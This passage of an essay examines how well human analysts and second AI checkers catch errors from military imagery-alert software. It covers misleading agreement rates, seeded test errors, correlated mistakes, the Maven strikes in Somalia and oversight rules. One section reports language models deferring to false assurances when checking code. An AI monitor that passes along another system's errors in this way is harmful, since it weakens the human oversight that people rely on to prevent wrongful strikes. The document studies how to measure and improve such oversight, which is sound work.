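Bainbridge suggests that operators practise unaided by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator if that is impossible. Brief switches seem to do little harm. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people hand over one of their three tasks to the software for ten minutes at a time, and found no lasting loss when they took it back. But the groups were small, and ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that working without the software isn't enough.

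Analysts may need feedback for practice without the AI's boxes to preserve their skills. An analyst who watches a live road without boxes never learns what she missed, and neither does a doctor who overlooks a growth. If somebody had already identified every vehicle in a recorded video, she could search it for 20 minutes and then see which ones she missed. This fits Bainbridge's account of how people acquire knowledge and Mackworth's finding that feedback slows the decline in detection during a watch. But nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves the skills of imagery analysts.

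Giving analysts the authority to slow the queue has the least evidence behind it. The evidence consists mostly of cases in which people lacked that authority or did not use it, and of experiments in which extra tasks made people check less. Still, analysts need to be able to delay an alert to check it properly. A supervisor could let them hold any alert without giving a reason, and leave holds out of their performance records. Other alerts pile up while an analyst checks one, so somebody has to decide in advance which alerts the team will leave unopened. The log should list these as unopened, because a commander may otherwise assume that an analyst dismissed them.

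The hold also has to work the way people under pressure expect. The Patriot commanders had a hold of this kind when they put their launchers on standby, but an order to ready the launchers caused them to fire. In an alert queue, ending a hold should only return the alert to the analyst's screen, and sending it on to the commander should take a separate decision.

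## Testing whether analysts catch the system's errors

A supervisor who rotates her analysts, trains them on failures and lets them hold alerts will want to know whether any of this works. The *agreement rate*, the share of alerts on which analysts approve what the system proposed, hardly helps her find out whether they catch errors. It is the easiest figure to get, because the software logs every approval and rejection.

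### What 97.5 percent agreement hides

In this invented example, a team handles 400 alerts, of which 20 are wrong. The analysts reject eight of the wrong alerts and two correct ones, so they miss 12 of the 20 errors, or 60 percent. Because they agreed with the system on 390 of the 400 alerts, or 97.5 percent, a commander could easily conclude that the software is good and the team careful. The analysts' checking raised the share of alerts the unit judged correctly to 96.5 percent, from the 95 percent it would have reached by accepting every alert.

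Other teams could have handled the same 400 alerts differently:

| Team | Agreement | Wrong alerts accepted | Alerts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 20 of 20 | 95% |
| Rejects ten alerts at random | 97.5% | 19.5 of 20 on average | 92.8% |
| The team in the example | 97.5% | 12 of 20 | 96.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | 95% | 0 of 20 | 100% |

The team that never looks has the highest agreement rate, and the perfect team has the lowest.

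The supervisor should instead count separately how many wrong alerts the analysts accept (12 of 20) and how many right alerts they reject (2 of 380, or about half a percent). Right alerts are so common that even a small change in the rejection rate matters. If the analysts rejected 2.1 percent of the right alerts, they would discard eight real ones and cancel the benefit of the eight errors they caught.

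Better software can have the same effect. Suppose an update leaves only four wrong alerts in 400, and the analysts check them as they did before. On average they now catch 1.6 errors and reject 2.1 real alerts, so the check does slightly more harm than good if both mistakes are equally serious. Often they are not, since accepting a wrong alert may lead to a strike. The unit can also reduce the harm from wrong rejections by sending rejected alerts to a second analyst instead of closing them.

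*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 test questions that a system passed to people because its AI model was unsure of the answer. The model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw its suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when they were right and 61 percent of the time when they were wrong. The overall adoption rate, about two thirds, does not show how little the participants distinguished between good and bad suggestions. A unit that sends its uncertain alerts to people relies on them to make this distinction.

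### How many wrong alerts a test needs

Twenty errors are too few for a reliable estimate. If 12 of 20 pass, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 39 to 78 percent. At one end the analysts catch most errors, and at the other they catch hardly more than a fifth. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, the supervisor needs roughly

*number of wrong alerts = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²*

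Estimating a catch rate of 60 percent to within ten points takes about 92 wrong alerts. If the software errs once in 20 alerts, collecting that many takes about 1,840 alerts, or more than 15 shifts of 120 alerts each. Somebody would also have to establish whether each of the 1,840 alerts was right, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are wrong. At ten minutes each, that takes over 300 hours. If the software errs once in 100 alerts, the test needs about 9,200 alerts.

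Comparing two arrangements requires even more wrong alerts. Suppose she starts hiding the label until the analyst has typed a first impression, hoping to cut the share of errors that analysts accept from 60 to 40 percent. She needs roughly 95 wrong alerts before the change and another 95 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement that large.

### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested their officers without waiting for a real threat to appear. With *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. After the officer responds, the screen shows that it was a test. The airport knows how many threats it projected, so it can calculate how many the officer missed.

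An imagery unit can plant seeded test items in the same way, but it needs a greater variety of them. To test for commission errors, it can use the pickup with the drainpipes, labeled "vehicle with mounted weapon". A truck without a bounding box, placed in a raw feed or among the discarded tiles that analysts audit, tests for omission errors. The unit also needs some alerts that it has confirmed are correct, so it can count how often analysts reject good advice.

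The best source of test cases is the unit's own archive, which includes objects that a patrol or later video has identified. Analysts may recognize composite images by a blurred edge or a shadow that falls the wrong way. After a software update, the unit can run the new version on the archive to measure how accurate the software is by itself. The errors it makes are the ones to plant next, because errors from an old version may be easier or harder to spot than the ones analysts now face.

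If each analyst receives four planted errors a shift, one analyst will need 23 shifts to reach 92, but a team of five will need less than a week. The clips have to differ, because 92 answers about the same ten clips mainly measure how hard those ten are. The team's result is also weak evidence about any one member, who will have seen fewer than 20 planted errors.

Planting errors changes the analysts' task because it makes errors more common. Four extra errors among 120 alerts raise the share of wrong alerts from 5 to about 8 percent. Wolfe's experiments showed that people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the test will probably slightly overstate how well the team catches errors. Analysts should know that the unit plants errors, but not which alerts contain them. If knowing this makes them check more carefully, that is a benefit as long as the planting continues.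 Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system when its failure rate is artificially raised, which is a risk if the unit plants too many errors.

A more serious danger, which airports face less, is that a planted truck could end up in a report and lead someone to send a drone, or a missile, to a real place. An airport officer who suspects a projected gun can open the bag. The software therefore has to withdraw each planted item as soon as the analyst decides, before anything leaves the queue. Where a report can lead to a strike within minutes, the unit should run the test on a copy of the queue instead.

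### The person, the software and both together

Counting accepted errors shows how well the check works, but another arrangement might work better. To find out, the unit needs to score the software alone, analysts who see no boxes or labels, and analysts who use the software, all on comparable clips. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give an example of why it takes all three. The researchers who ran it kept the display, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same, and changed the task:

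| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks people were more accurate with the AI than without it, so a test that didn't also measure the AI alone would have made both look like successes. For the hotel reviews, however, the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

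Their meta-analysis finds the same pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI outperformed people. Losses appeared in tasks where people chose from fixed options, as an analyst does when approving or rejecting an alert. Showing people confidence scores or explanations made no measurable difference on average.

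*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), gives little support to the idea that the problem was fading. It draws on 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

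The 2026 analysis has some weaknesses. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. It also excludes simple predictive models and classifiers, so it is more relevant to the chatbot in the Chinese ship case than to software that draws boxes around trucks. The 2024 review mostly covers older kinds of AI and is probably more relevant to that software.

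These averages are not a good reason to remove the analyst. A unit can't know whether its software or its analysts are better until it has tested both. Most such experiments also treat every wrong answer as equally bad, while a commander may accept slightly lower accuracy to avoid one disastrous strike. But the averages do undermine the common assumption that adding a person can only help. Both reviews suggest dividing the work so that people and software each do the part they are better at. In 2024, only three experiments had tried this with fixed sub-tasks, and their gain could have been due to chance. In 2026, studies with some division of labour showed better results, though they may have differed from the others in other ways too.

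### When the analyst and the software make the same mistake

Suppose analysts who see no labels report a truck in one in ten clips that don't contain one. If their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, they would accept about two of the 20 wrong alerts in the example, but they accepted 12. Either the label influenced them, or the software tends to fail on clips that would fool anybody, such as one showing a haystack with a truck-shaped shadow.

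To find out whether the label or the poor images cause the errors, the unit can show the 20 clips without labels to other analysts. If they mistake only two for trucks, the label probably causes most of the errors, and hiding it at first should help. If they mistake ten, hiding the label will achieve little, because the images are too poor for both people and software. Those analysts need another sensor or a longer stretch of video. If an analyst misreads every clip that the software misreads, her check catches none of its errors, however diligent she is. Likewise, two checkers who rely on the same outdated record won't catch the errors it causes, as may have happened in Minab.

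*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind for doctors who use language models, in which a hospital records whether doctor and model err on the same cases. It cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements from a working clinic. The audit needs cases with known answers and must be repeated after each change, which is a burden where the vendor updates its software often. An imagery unit would face the same burden, but it can't assume that last year's result still holds unless it repeats the test. An update may remove the errors analysts used to catch and leave those that analysts also make.

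### A language model as the second checker

Since people tire and defer, a unit might have a second AI check the first, but this helps less if the two make similar mistakes. If each accepted 30 percent of wrong alerts, 9 percent would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, and 30 percent if their mistakes were identical. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy.

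A second model can also make mistakes by relying on the first one's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this by giving language models pairs of code functions, one with a security hole and one with the hole repaired, along with notes from a *static analyser*, a program that inspects code without running it. Some of the notes falsely described the vulnerable function as having the necessary safety check (a false assurance) or the repaired function as lacking it (a false alarm).

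False alarms did not significantly harm the performance of any of the 11 model configurations. The models typically checked the flagged line, found the safety check and dismissed the alarm. False assurances did more harm. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64 percent when they contained a false assurance. Four of the seven models in a later replication lost 13 to 19 points. Deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances.

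When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances, almost as high a share as the 79 percent of false alarms. The model could usually spot a false assurance but had not checked for one earlier, much like an analyst who sees no alerts and assumes the road is empty.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims seemed to solve the problem at first, but the effect mostly disappeared on a new set of functions. A separate step that listed the claims the code contradicted worked better, raising detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent on 300 new pairs. For another model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and may have been due to chance.

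The study covers isolated functions in two programming languages, so its percentages won't apply to drone video. But an AI checker that reads "no weapon visible" before it examines the clip is in a similar position. A unit that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the first model's conclusion from the second model, and test the second model with planted errors as it does its analysts. It should plant at least as many false assurances as false alarms.

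### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders can't plant errors in a military queue. They can count strikes and deaths, as Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, did with the monitoring group Airwars. Maven's computer vision reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side of that date (the deaths per strike follow from them):

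| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at a minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes grew 2.4-fold, from 64 to 153. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine strikes) to slightly more than one in five (somewhat over 30), but a difference that size could arise by chance even if the risk per strike had not changed.

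Other things also changed. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. Before that, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

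The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes nine months under them. If strikes climbed from spring 2017, the rules are a likelier cause than the software. A monthly count would show when strikes rose, but it couldn't separate Maven's effect from that of anything else that changed that December. A country with the same new rules but no Maven would make a better comparison. The Pentagon presumably knows which strikes began with a Maven detection, and comparing those with other strikes from the same months would be even better.

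Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that conclusion and make it hard to argue that the software visibly protected Somali civilians, but they can't establish that Maven caused the rise. Maven could have worked as its founders intended and still contributed to the rise, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster, and more strikes kill more civilians if the risk per strike stays the same.

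The counts also can't show whether analysts caught the software's errors. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the detection accuracy of the first Maven models below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the military had gathered the footage that first trained the models. If they did, much would have depended on the people who checked the detections. Anyone judging their work would need the alerts, including those the analysts rejected, which therefore never led to a strike.

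### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the rules discussed here. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must in most cases confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

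The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Awareness is also a weak standard, since teaching people about automation bias didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed in Skitka's experiment. Adding a busy second crew member didn't reduce that number either, so the two-person rule may achieve less than it seems to.

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as law enforcement and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not normally apply to an army's imagery filter.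 A border agency that bought the same filter to watch for migrants might have to comply.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows for functions that identify potential targets and cue them to the operator. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and for displays that trained operators can readily understand therefore apply to cueing software inside a missile battery.

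It is much less clear whether the directive covers decision support such as the Maven Smart System, because the people who use Maven order strikes with some other system. Read literally, the directive applies to the weapon used in the strike and not to the alert that led to it, although a wrong alert can lead a commander to aim a reliable weapon at a school. The Pentagon could extend the directive's testing requirements to decision support in a separate policy.

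The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) covers military AI in general but isn't legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, well enough to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias." A state could meet this request by running a training course without measuring whether it had any effect.

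The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In May 2025, their expert group produced a provisional text, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." Because it includes the word "detect," this text comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a test.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted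 the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

Even a strong treaty might not cover alert systems. The talks in Geneva concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Shabibi's article says that this definition would exclude Maven. The laws of war apply whatever the outcome of the talks. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to protect them. If planting errors in a queue is feasible, and doing so shows that analysts approve 60 percent of wrong alerts, a commander will find it harder to argue that the analysts' approval was a sufficient precaution.

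### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them, which is to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to a person at the end of the process who could not have prevented the error.

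Much of the evidence on automation bias supports his first point. Experts and novices both follow wrong advice, and warnings do little to prevent it. The Patriot crews are an example of his second point. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for an officer who, in Hawley's view, had done what the Army trained him to do.

How well people can oversee a system depends on how their work is designed. In experiments, giving people access to the raw data, letting trainees see an automated aid fail, and having people decide before they see an AI's suggestion each reduced some errors. If a new display or procedure can reduce errors, it is too strong to say that people are unable to oversee the system. A unit can measure how well its own analysts catch the system's errors and improve the design until it is good enough.

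This reply is correct, but the improvements were partial, and most came from short experiments with people who were not doing their own jobs. Green's second point also still applies to any rule that requires oversight but doesn't require a test of it. An agency can comply with such a rule and feel reassured even if its analysts catch only one error in ten.

Green's proposal is closer to the reply than his objection suggests. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Seeded tests could supply much of that evidence. For a classified system, a parliamentary committee or an inspector general would have to conduct the review in place of the public.

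Whoever reviews the evidence should also choose the test items, because a unit that picks its own can pass by planting errors that are easy to spot. The reviewer would have to set the required catch rate before seeing the results and base it on what an alert can lead to. Missing 60 percent of errors might be tolerable if an approved alert only sends a second drone. If the same team approves missile targets and no redesign lowers that figure, Green's argument implies that the military should not use the system for that purpose, however many people have to sign off on each strike.
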